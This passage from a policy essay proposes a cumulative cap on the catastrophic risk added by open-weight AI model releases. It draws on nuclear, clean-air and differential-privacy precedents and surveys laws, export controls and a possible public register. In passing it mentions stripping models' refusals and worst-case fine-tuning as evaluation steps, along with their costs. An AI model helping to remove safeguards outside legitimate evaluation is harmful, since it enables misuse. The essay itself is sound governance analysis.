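A limit on the risk added by each release gives developers a reason to publish a dangerous model in stages, but staging doesn't get around a cap on the total increase. Suppose R5's developer makes six versions, each adding 0.1 to the risk of the one before. The first brings the cumulative increase to 1.5, and releasing any of the other five would exceed the cap.

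This works only if every release counts toward the cap. If the keeper exempted releases that add 0.1 or less, to save paperwork, all six versions would get through. Pollution law has the same weak point. In July 2026 the Environmental Integrity Project (2026) gave notice that it planned to sue over data centres in Texas. It alleges that their developers avoided stricter permits by presenting each data centre, and each power plant beside it, as a separate source below the threshold for major polluters.

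Better defences can make R5's release acceptable. Suppose faster software patching, DNA screening and new vaccines cut all risk by a quarter. With R5 public, the risk would be 2.25 instead of 3.0. That is 1.25 above the baseline, so R5 would now pass.

Part of that room comes from defences against dangers that existed before any release. If the keeper counted only the risk from the releases, a cut of a quarter would reduce it from 2.0 to 1.5, and R5 would exactly fill the budget. With a cut of a fifth, the two methods would disagree. The level with R5 would be 2.4, or 1.4 above the baseline and within the cap, but the releases would account for 1.6, which is over the cap. Measuring the rise above the baseline is simpler and tracks how dangerous the world is. Counting only the risk from the releases is fairer if the purpose is to limit open releases, but it requires an estimate of the risk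 without them. The keeper should choose a method before anyone knows which candidate it will favour.

The defences also have to last as long as the weights. If a government stopped paying for them after R5's release, the risk would return to 3.0.

### A ceiling over small steps at nuclear plants

American nuclear operators often want to change how they run their plants, for example by testing certain valves less often. Each change may add a little risk for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains how it weighs requests for such changes in Regulatory Guide 1.174. It announced the guide's third revision in *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). The guide's main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that would damage a reactor's core.

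| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | NRC's approach |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers the change even if nobody has calculated the plant's total |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

A second set of limits, each ten times lower, covers accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby.

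Suppose a plant's core damage frequency is 7 in 100,000. The operator could make three changes that each add slightly less than 1 in 100,000 and stay just under the limit of 10 in 100,000, but a fourth would exceed it. The limit on each change prevents a sudden large increase, while the limit on the total keeps small increases from adding up indefinitely. An AI risk budget could use both. With only a cumulative cap of 1.5, a developer could publish R4 first and use 1.4 of it in a day. Adding a limit of 1.0 on each release would prevent that.

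The lowest tier looks like a loophole, because a hundred changes that each added 0.9 in 1,000,000 would together add 9 in 100,000 without any of them requiring a calculation of the total. NRC deals with this mainly by keeping track of past changes. Operators should report the effect of earlier changes that their risk model does not yet include, and show that they use risk analysis to make plants safer as well as to justify changes. If a plant's total appears to be well above 1 in 10,000, the operator should look for ways to lower it. This safeguard is softer than a firm cap. It is probably adequate when one operator runs the plant and knows its history, but it would work less well for twenty AI developers who each add 0.09.

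The NRC also lets operators combine several changes in one request, so that changes that reduce risk can offset changes that increase it. But operators should not use a reduction in risk from rare events, such as earthquakes, to offset an increase in risk from fairly likely accidents. Similarly, an AI risk budget should not let better defences against hacking offset the risk from a model that helps people make pathogens.

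### An allowance for clean air

The US Clean Air Act has included something very close to a cumulative risk budget since 1977. In areas where the air is clean, new factories and power plants may add only a fixed amount of pollution to a baseline. *Prevention of Significant Deterioration New Source Review*, a 2007 proposal from the US Environmental Protection Agency, calls these allowances "increments".

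U.S. Code's *Increments and ceilings* sets the increment, or allowed increase, in average yearly sulphur dioxide at 2 micrograms per cubic metre in the most protected areas, such as large national parks, 20 in the middle class of areas and 40 in the least protected. Pollution must also stay within the national air quality standards, even if part of the increment is left. EPA added increments for fine particles in 2010, so a budget can start with a few hazards and add others later. For example, a July 2026 table from the Texas Secretary of State lists the maximum increment consumed for fine particles over 24 hours as 6 micrograms per cubic metre, out of an allowable 9.

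The program's bookkeeping has been much worse than its design. Stensvaag (2006), in *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*, found that officials rarely measured the baseline and had never written down the local ceilings it implied. Each area's baseline date depended on when somebody first applied for a large enough permit, a process that Stensvaag (2005) called random and chaotic. Officials then tracked use of the increment with computer models of emissions instead of measuring the air.

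Those calculations could understate how much existing plants might emit. Suppose a plant has a permit to emit 600 tons of sulphur dioxide a year but has recently emitted 300. The next applicant could count only the 300, although nothing stopped the first plant from going back to 600. An AI assessor would make the same mistake by counting only what misusers have done with R4 so far, when they could do more with its weights.

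EPA also advised that applicants could use a more sophisticated model if a simple, cautious one predicted too much pollution. This is reasonable, since better models can correct an overestimate. But if applicants look for a better model only when they fail, the errors that remain will mostly be in their favour. AI assessors should choose their method before testing a candidate and use it whatever the result.

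Stensvaag accepts that a plant should be able to rely on the forecast behind its own permit, but argues that the next applicant should have to account for the pollution that monitors actually find. Under the same rule for AI, R4's developer would not be at fault if later tests showed R4 to be more dangerous than anyone could have known, but R5's developer would have to start from the corrected total.

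### Privacy losses that add up

Each time a data agency answers a question about a group of people, it gives away a little about each of them. Like published weights, the answers cannot be recalled, and many answers that are harmless on their own can together reveal somebody's record. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, limits this loss of privacy by adding random noise to the answers. An answer has a privacy loss of at most ε if including or leaving out any one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718.

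Suppose the agency gives two answers with losses ε₁ and ε₂, using fresh noise each time. Each answer changes the probability by at most its own factor, so the probability of any pair of results changes by at most

e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

The total loss is therefore at most the sum of the individual losses, even if someone chooses the second question after seeing the first answer. An agency with a total budget of 1 can give ten answers with a loss of 0.1 each, and then it has to stop.

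Simple addition often overstates the total loss. Mathematicians have proved a tighter limit, which the agency can safely use if it accepts a small chance that the limit fails. With that chance set at one in a million, the limit for 100 answers with a loss of 0.1 each is about 6.3 instead of 10.

Nobody has a comparable theorem for AI models. In the earlier example of one model that plans attacks and another that writes the code, an assessor who tested each separately and added the results would record zero instead of 0.8. The increases from each release do sum to the total, but only if assessors measure each one with all the earlier models available to the attacker. It is safer to estimate the total afresh for each candidate and use the sum of past entries as a check. This also keeps old errors from building up.

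### Capping the level or the yearly rise

A regulator could cap how much risk may rise each year instead of capping its level. Suppose the limit is 0.5 a year and one model is ready each year. R1 to R4 would pass. R5 would add 0.6 and fail, but its developer could publish a version that adds 0.5 and wait a year to publish the rest. After ten years at the limit, the total increase would be 5.0. Like a limit on each release, a yearly cap therefore lets total risk keep growing.

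A yearly cap on the risk that releases add can limit cumulative risk if defences keep improving. Suppose defences remove a quarter of the existing risk each year and releases then add 0.5. The total will settle at 2.0, where defences remove as much each year as releases add. If defences stop improving, the total will climb by 0.5 a year indefinitely.

For weights that nobody can recall, the cap on the level of risk matters more than a yearly limit. Adding a yearly limit helps because it gives defenders time to prepare, but even a steady level of risk does harm for as long as it lasts. If the risk stayed at the capped level of 2.5 for a century, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 22%, compared with about 10% at the baseline.

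### One budget for everyone, or one each

Whether one developer's release leaves less room under the cap for others depends on how the models' risks combine. If only the most capable model matters, the cap of 1.5 amounts to a ceiling of 2.5 for every model. R5 would exceed that ceiling even if it came first, so R1 to R4 have not reduced what R5's developer could release.

If the models help with different harms and their risks add, R5 adds only 0.6, and who may publish depends on the release order. In the example's order, R1 to R4 can be published and R5 can't. If R5, R4 and R3 had come first, they would have used exactly 1.5, and the developers of R1 and R2 would have had to keep their models private.

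Separate budgets stop the first developers from using up the whole cap. Suppose the risks add and each of the five developers gets 0.3. R1 and R2 fit within their budgets, but the other three don't, so two-thirds of the 1.5 goes unused. If developers could trade budgets, R1's developer could sell its spare 0.1 to R3's, and R5's developer could sell 0.2 to R4's. The developers could then publish R1 to R4, with a total increase of 1.4, and R5's developer would be paid for not releasing R5.

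But if every new company received another 0.3, twenty companies could add 6.0. Privacy budgets have the same problem. If two agencies hold the same records and each allows a privacy loss of 1, someone who queries both can cause a total loss of 2. Individual budgets therefore have to be shares of a fixed total, and a newcomer's share has to come from someone else's or from a reserve.

Under American air law, when two states disagreed over a pollution increment, EPA's policy was that new sources in each state could use at most half of it at the state line. With EPA's approval, a governor may also leave out pollution from new foreign sources when checking whether the state has kept within its increments. This protects local firms from losing room to foreign ones, but people still breathe the foreign pollution. A country that left foreign models out of its AI risk budget would likewise be fairer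 to its own developers but underestimate the danger to its people. It could keep totals with and without foreign models, and use the full total to decide how much defence it needs.

### How developers would respond

A first-come, first-served shared budget encourages developers to rush. When risks add and only 0.6 is left, two developers whose models each need 0.5 both have a reason to cut their safety testing short. EPA allocated increments this way even though it doubted that the method would be adequate in the long run, and Stensvaag found that it had persisted almost everywhere. He cites a facility near Denali in Alaska that was expected to use 88% of one short-term increment. New York was stricter, normally limiting each project to 25% of the available yearly increment. Whoever manages an AI budget could also assess all the candidates from the same few months together, so that finishing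 a week earlier would bring no advantage.

Developers would also want their models to look weak. If R5's developer persuaded assessors that R5 would take the risk to 2.5 rather than 3.0, R5 would pass. The developer would also benefit from lenient tests of R1 to R4, since those models determine how much room is left. Companies that sell closed models would have the opposite interest. Assessors who work for neither side should therefore carry out the worst-case fine-tuning. If a model's risk turned out to have been underestimated, a regulator could deduct the difference from the developer's next allowance, but could not recall the released weights.

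Investment in defence is the most welcome response, but a shared budget could discourage it. Before R5's release, defences that cut all risk by a quarter bring the risk to 1.8 and leave 0.7 of unused room under the cap. If R5's developer paid for those defences, a rival could then use the room for its own release. Giving whoever funds defences first claim on the room those defences create would solve this.

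But if developers can use all the restored room, the risk will tend to return to the cap no matter how good the defences become. Stensvaag thought EPA had run its programme to leave as much room as possible for industrial growth. An AI regulator could let developers use only half of the gain. In the example, the better defences lower the increase before R5 from 1.4 to 0.8, a gain of 0.6. If the regulator lowered the cap by half the gain, to 1.2, R5's increase of 1.25 would narrowly exceed it. The public would keep some of the added safety, but developers would have less reason to pay for better defences.

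### When the estimates are too rough

One objection to a cap is that nobody can estimate the risk of catastrophe to one decimal place. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts AI with nuclear engineering, where analysts can often use past failure rates of components. AI risk estimates are mostly qualitative, and the numerical ones often come from consulting experts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also describes a lack of stable scientific consensus.

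The cap could instead be set in terms of capability. Suppose again that R4 scores 50 on a hacking test and R5 scores 60. A cap of 50 on scores after worst-case fine-tuning would allow R4 and block R5 without any estimate of catastrophes. But any capability cap misses the combined risk from many weaker models and does not adjust when defences change.

The keeper can also use a safety margin. If the estimate of the total could be wrong by 0.3 in either direction, the keeper can approve a release only if it keeps the estimated increase at 1.2 or less. R3 passes at 0.9 and R4 fails at 1.4. If better measurement reduced the possible error to 0.1, R4 would pass, so developers would have a reason to pay for it.

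The NRC uses numerical limits without treating them as exact. It calls the lines between its categories "intentionally blurry" and examines a request more closely as the request nears a line. It also acknowledges that the size of the risks missing from an analysis is difficult, if not impossible, to determine, so it requires several independent layers of protection regardless of the calculated result. But AI risk estimates are much rougher than the NRC's. For now, a ceiling on hacking capability seems feasible, while a budget in catastrophes per 1,000 years would mostly reflect the assumptions used to set it.

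### Benefits and latecomers

A cap on risk does not account for a model's benefits. If each catastrophe would kill a million people, as in the earlier calculation, the 0.6 that R5 adds means 600 expected deaths a year. A model that greatly sped up medical research might save more people than that, but the cap would still prevent the release of its weights.

Whoever sets the cap can consider the expected benefits of open models in general, but a particular model may have exceptional benefits. Under NRC practice, when a change comes close to the limits, the operator should describe its benefit relative to the added risk and say whether a less risky version would be practical. An AI regulator could ask developers for the same information and, in a rare case, raise the cap by a stated amount and publish its reasons. That would be better than quietly lowering the model's risk estimate until it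 fits under the cap.

Auctioning the remaining room under the cap would favour the developers who expect to earn the most from it, but expected earnings are a poor guide to public benefit. A university that wants to give away a model for tropical diseases might lose to a company with a chatbot. A regulator could set some room aside for models that would benefit the public but earn little.

Latecomers have a fair complaint if risks add. R5's developer may find none of the risk budget left, even if it is more careful than the others or works in a country that had no AI industry when R1 came out. Auctions help less here than they do with pollution, because a pollution permit can expire, while a published model permanently uses up part of the budget. A regulator could instead make the budget available in portions, such as 0.5 every three years. In the meantime, latecomers could still publish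 models that add nothing to the total, which might satisfy a university but probably not a company that hopes to lead the field.

Periodic reviews would let the keeper adjust the cap when better evidence emerges or when the public will accept a different level of risk. The danger is that reviewers will raise the cap whenever releases use it up. If they added 0.5 each time, the cap would follow the releases upward just as a rolling baseline does. The keeper should therefore set the review dates in advance, and reviewers should not treat a lack of room under the cap as a reason to raise it.

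### What people have proposed so far

Nobody seems to have proposed a numerical cumulative risk budget for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues come close. In their framework, a model crosses a risk threshold when the danger from its capabilities, its possible misusers and the settings in which people use it exceeds what society can safely absorb, so society's resilience in effect sets the size of the budget. But they recommend an overall judgement about each release, and they neither put a number on the total nor count each release's risk against it. DeepSeek's records of cumulative contributions could supply something like the entries for such a count, but its red lines have no numerical limits to compare them with.

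## Who would keep the account, and whom it would bind

A cap on the total works only if someone keeps the running count, and no single developer can do that. Whoever keeps it has to test every company's models the same way, measure them all from the same date and know about every release. R5's developer can download and test R1 to R4, but it can't see what its rivals are about to publish, and those rivals have little reason to accept its results.

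*Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) points out that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against a changing standard and without outside oversight. Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Anyone who wanted to know how much risk these releases had added in total would have had to test all the models from scratch.

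### Four possible keepers

| Keeper | Access | Independence | Expertise | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers jointly | Members' models, even before release | Weak | Strongest on training and fine-tuning | Members only |
| Independent evaluator | Any published model, others by invitation | Depends on who pays | Good, but with less computing power | Can test any published model, can bind nobody |
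| National regulator | Can demand unreleased models from domestic companies | Free of the companies, exposed to politics | Can use secret information about weapons, but may lack staff | Can test any published model, can bind only those under its law |
| International body | Whatever its members allow | Good if no country dominates it | Has to borrow experts from its members | Potentially every member country |

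Developers know most about their own models, but competition law may restrict how they coordinate. If five rivals agreed that one of them would not publish R5, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel keeping a product off the market. A bipartisan bill that Senator Schiff's office (2026) announced in July would let AI companies share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, with protections against anti-competitive behaviour. Sharing test results might fit under such a law, but deciding together which competitor may publish would go much further.

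Independent evaluators already do some of the work. Concordia AI, for example, runs a monitoring platform. But if R1's developer hires one evaluator and R5's developer hires another, neither will add up the risk across all five releases, even if both do excellent work.

A regulator, unlike an evaluator, can require developers to submit a model before release. How much this achieves depends on the regulator's staff and powers. One proposed American framework would require CAISI, the US government's evaluation centre, to assess frontier models before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concluded that the requirement would be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allowed.

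An international body would have the widest reach but would be the hardest to create. Governments tried to agree on AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Özcan and colleagues recount that the resulting declaration had 64 signatories, not including the United States and the United Kingdom, and endorsed open-source AI without addressing the most advanced models. A more modest precedent is the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which routinely evaluates how new technologies affect the chemical weapons treaties and advises governments, but leaves any action to them.

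The organisation that counts releases need not be the one that forbids them. Once the weights are public, an evaluator in any country can test them without the developer's consent, but forbidding the next release requires legal power over its developer. It therefore seems sensible to let one or more evaluators keep the count now and let governments decide later what to do with it. Separating the two jobs would also spare the evaluators some pressure, since a regulator that has approved R4 may not want to learn that R4 was more dangerous than it thought.

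### What current laws require

No known law in force requires anyone to add up the risk from several developers' releases. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI by having developers write, follow and publish safety frameworks. Each framework covers one company.

| Instrument | Status on 5 December 2026 | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
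| New York's RAISE Act | Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | In force, with a voluntary code | Evaluation, adversarial testing, incident reports and security for models with systemic risk |
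| White House Accord | Voluntary commitments from September 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Proposal in Congress | Evaluations by independent organisations, no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal in Congress | Approval before release, evaluations by independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards |

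If the developers of R1 to R5 obeyed every rule and commitment now in force, each would publish a framework and report its incidents, and some would pay for an audit. Risk would still rise by 2.0, and no report would include that figure.

Many releases also fall outside these rules. New York's duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, November 2026), so a small company could publish a long series of models without being covered. The Accord's deadline for hiring auditors applies to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters, December 2026). All six are American, but most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin, 2026).

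The EU's rules extend a little further down the chain. Tse and colleagues explain that a person who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This could cover someone who removes R4's refusals and reposts the model, if that person can be identified.

The three American proposals would go well beyond the laws in force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow. This is the closest any of the three comes to a yearly cap, but new companies could still push up the total. Most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months.

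A regulator that can set standards and block a release could enforce a cumulative cap, such as a ceiling on hacking scores. The proposals, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, would not require this. The regulator could instead compare each model with the previous one, and a full licensing system would then allow R1 to R5.

Some advocacy groups want Congress to take some of that discretion away from the companies. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. FAR.AI, another signatory, tested Inkling before its release, so it has some stake in more testing. The letter's main point still holds for a cumulative cap, since companies can hardly decide among themselves how much danger everyone else should accept.

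### When one country observes the cap

Suppose Country A enforces the cap of 1.5 and Country B has no cap. As in most of the invented example, only the most capable open-weight model matters. R4 is public, so the risk is 2.4, and a developer in Country A has just finished R5. The effect of withholding R5 depends on what Country B's developers do.

| What Country B's developers publish (invented example) | Risk if R5 is public | Risk if A withholds R5 | Effect of withholding over ten years |
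|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing above R4's level | 3.0 throughout | 2.4 throughout | 0.0060 fewer expected catastrophes |
| An equal of R5 after two years | 3.0 throughout | 2.4 for two years, then 3.0 | 0.0012 fewer |
| A model at 2.9 now and one at 3.3 later | 3.0 for three years, then 3.3 | 2.9 for two years, then 3.3 | 0.0001 more |

At a million deaths per catastrophe, these effects come to 6,000 fewer expected deaths, 1,200 fewer and 100 more.

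Restraint lowers the total if Country B's developers can't match R5 or choose not to. They might lack the chips, or depend on research and weights that companies in Country A used to publish. They might also stop because their own government is worried.

If they catch up after two years, restraint has only delayed the rise in risk. The delay still avoids two years of added risk at the start, when defenders have had the least time to prepare. A government that expects only a delay should use the time to work on vaccines, software patching and DNA screening, because otherwise it will face the same danger two years later and be little better prepared.

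In the last row, R5 is withheld and customers who wanted it use the model at 2.9 instead. Their money and feedback help that model's developer publish the stronger model after two years rather than three. Withholding R5 therefore lowers the risk by 0.1 for two years and then raises it by 0.3 for one, which does slightly more harm than good. This result depends on the invented numbers. If losing Country A's customers would not have slowed that developer at all, withholding R5 would have helped a little.

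David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, seems to have something like the last row in mind. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that a regulator would handicap the United States relative to China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". In a related complaint, a group of senators argues in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Schiff's office, 2026) that the administration's own ad hoc restrictions increase the incentive to adopt open-weight models from China. If so, restricting closed models can push users towards open ones.

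Webster notes that a Chinese regulation on generative AI commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Tse and colleagues report that a national standards committee has urged model providers and open-source communities to develop shared rules. Z.AI also let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. None of this amounts to a cap, and Sacks may be right about China, but these measures suggest that Chinese developers would not publish just any model.

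Chinese companies now publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so an American cap would have little direct effect on the open frontier, and a Chinese cap would have much more. However, a Chinese cap would not bind American developers, who could undo its effect.

### What export controls can reach

Governments most often use export controls when a developer is outside their scheme. In the Lawfare article *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that these controls can still work once a model's weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints.

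On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for customers worldwide. The order was blunt, but it worked because Anthropic hosts both models. A similar order to Z.AI about GLM-5.3 would not have affected the copies people had already downloaded.

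A government could instead require a licence before publication. The United States has tended to exempt published weights from its controls. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the Biden administration's January 2025 rule covered some closed weights but excluded any that the developer had made public. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. An article in Just Security objects that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users were, which would destroy open access, and would do little about misuse at home. Both objections are sound if the control covers every open model. They are weaker if it covers only the few models that would break a cap, because the cap is meant to prevent open access to those.

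A country also can't license what foreigners publish abroad, and contract terms don't help much either. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although its licence prohibited it.

That leaves controls on the chips needed to train the next model. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says these seem to limit Chinese companies' computing power but did not stop DeepSeek from producing competitive open-weight models, partly because developers found more efficient methods. Smuggling weakens the controls further. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed, and he said he had not known about it. A second article in Just Security concludes that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine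 who leads in AI. In the invented example, they can lengthen the two-year delay but probably can't make it permanent.

Websites that host models could also control access to them. Tse and colleagues call these sites the natural place to do so once the developer no longer decides who gets the model, and name Hugging Face, GitHub and the Chinese site ModelScope. They also warn that use restrictions often disappear when somebody reposts an altered version. Like deleting copies, access controls would mainly stop casual misusers.

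### Huang, Amodei and the case for open models

In July 2026, four days after reports that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models, Huang used his first post on X to promote the open letter on open weights that Microsoft also published. "Open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity, accelerate innovation and diffusion, and enable sovereignty," he wrote, as quoted in Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

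The letter compares open weights with the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. Companies and universities can adapt an open model, keep their data to themselves and avoid depending on one supplier. Competition lowers prices. The signatories accept that open weights carry risks. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and public investment in shared evaluation tools, and they oppose premature restrictions.

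A good cap would account for these real benefits. The standard of demonstrated harm works well for frauds and minor break-ins, which happen often enough for people to learn from them, but poorly for pandemics, because the demonstration could kill millions of people.

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic three days later and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, in which case it would hardly matter whether its weights were open. His second was misuse, and he thought open-weight models might carry more of that risk than closed ones. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, since terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

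Amodei proposed restricting sales of advanced chips to China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would have to be global, so China would have to take part. He thought this might be possible, at least for biological weapons, because China has its own reasons to fear them.

Both men's companies have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who runs large models, so it gains when thousands of firms run their own, and it loses sales when governments restrict exports. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (Tom's Hardware) reports that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which both sell such access, signed later.

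Anthropic sells closed models that compete with free ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Sacks and others accuse rules presented as safety measures of potentially entrenching the largest companies. Mandatory tests are easier for rich companies to afford, though Amodei welcomed proposals that would exempt startups' and universities' less capable models. Restrictions on chips would also slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

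Some critics accuse Anthropic of wanting too much regulation, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says a leaked bill the company had circulated was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release. Both criticisms could be right, since a company may like rules that burden its rivals more than itself. A commercial interest is a good reason to check a company's claims, but it does not make them false.

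Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a position between the two. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but denies that they should therefore be exempt from rules on risk. Huang and Amodei disagree less about measurement than their argument suggests. The letter asks for rigorous evaluation, and Amodei wrote that the risk of open models should emerge from testing "rather than be decided in advance", so neither should object to a public record of test results.

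### A register that could start now

The least demanding version of the account is a public register of open-weight releases. It would need no new law, because anyone may download the models and test them. AISI, CAISI or Concordia AI could start one, and the results would be more credible if an American and a Chinese organisation ran the same tests separately.

An entry would give the model's name, its developer, the model it was built on and the date its weights became downloadable. For each risk domain, it would also give the model's score, the best open-weight score on the day before the release, and the best open-weight score at a fixed baseline date, such as the end of 2023. In the invented example, where the best score rises from 10 to 60, R5's entry would show a score 10 points above the previous best and 50 above the baseline. For R6, the exact copy, those figures would be 0 and 50.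 The register's front page would show the cumulative rise in capability, here 50 points, with its date.

Some of the information may soon come from developers. A June 2026 draft of federal legislation would have required frontier developers to publish a report with each new model, including its release date and risk assessments, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July version of the FRONTIER Act included a public registry, which *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, describes as a list of developers. Adding their releases to the registry would be a small change.

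Testing models for hacking ability would be fairly cheap. AISI's set of short tasks uses at most 875 million tokens per model (70 tasks, five attempts each, 2.5 million tokens per attempt), which costs about $2,600 at an assumed $3 per million tokens. Ten simulated network attacks at the price of GLM-5.2 add $460, and removing a model's refusals costs perhaps $1,200, the figure for GLM-5.3. If the keeper tested 40 new models and retested 40 old ones each year, computing would cost about $340,000. Ten staff at an assumed $250,000 each would bring the total to nearly $3 million a year. This estimate is rough, but the cost would have to be a hundred times higher to become a serious objection for a large government.

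Full worst-case fine-tuning takes far more computing power and rarer skills than removing a model's refusals. A keeper without these resources would have to label its scores as lower bounds. In biology, it would have to rely mostly on written tests, because a laboratory trial for every model would be slow and expensive.

The register could not stop a release, and most entries would appear only after the weights were public. It would measure capability, and others would have to estimate the expected number of catastrophes. It would miss models that are dangerous only in combination unless somebody thought to test them together. Developers in any country could ignore it, but a regulator that later wanted to set a cap would have a record to start from.

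Publishing the account might also help attackers, because a ranking of open-weight models by their usefulness for making pathogens would show them which one to download. For biology, the keeper could publish the cumulative rise in risk and give the scores of individual models only to governments and vetted researchers. Outsiders would then be less able to check the figure, but a second organisation with the same access could check it for them.
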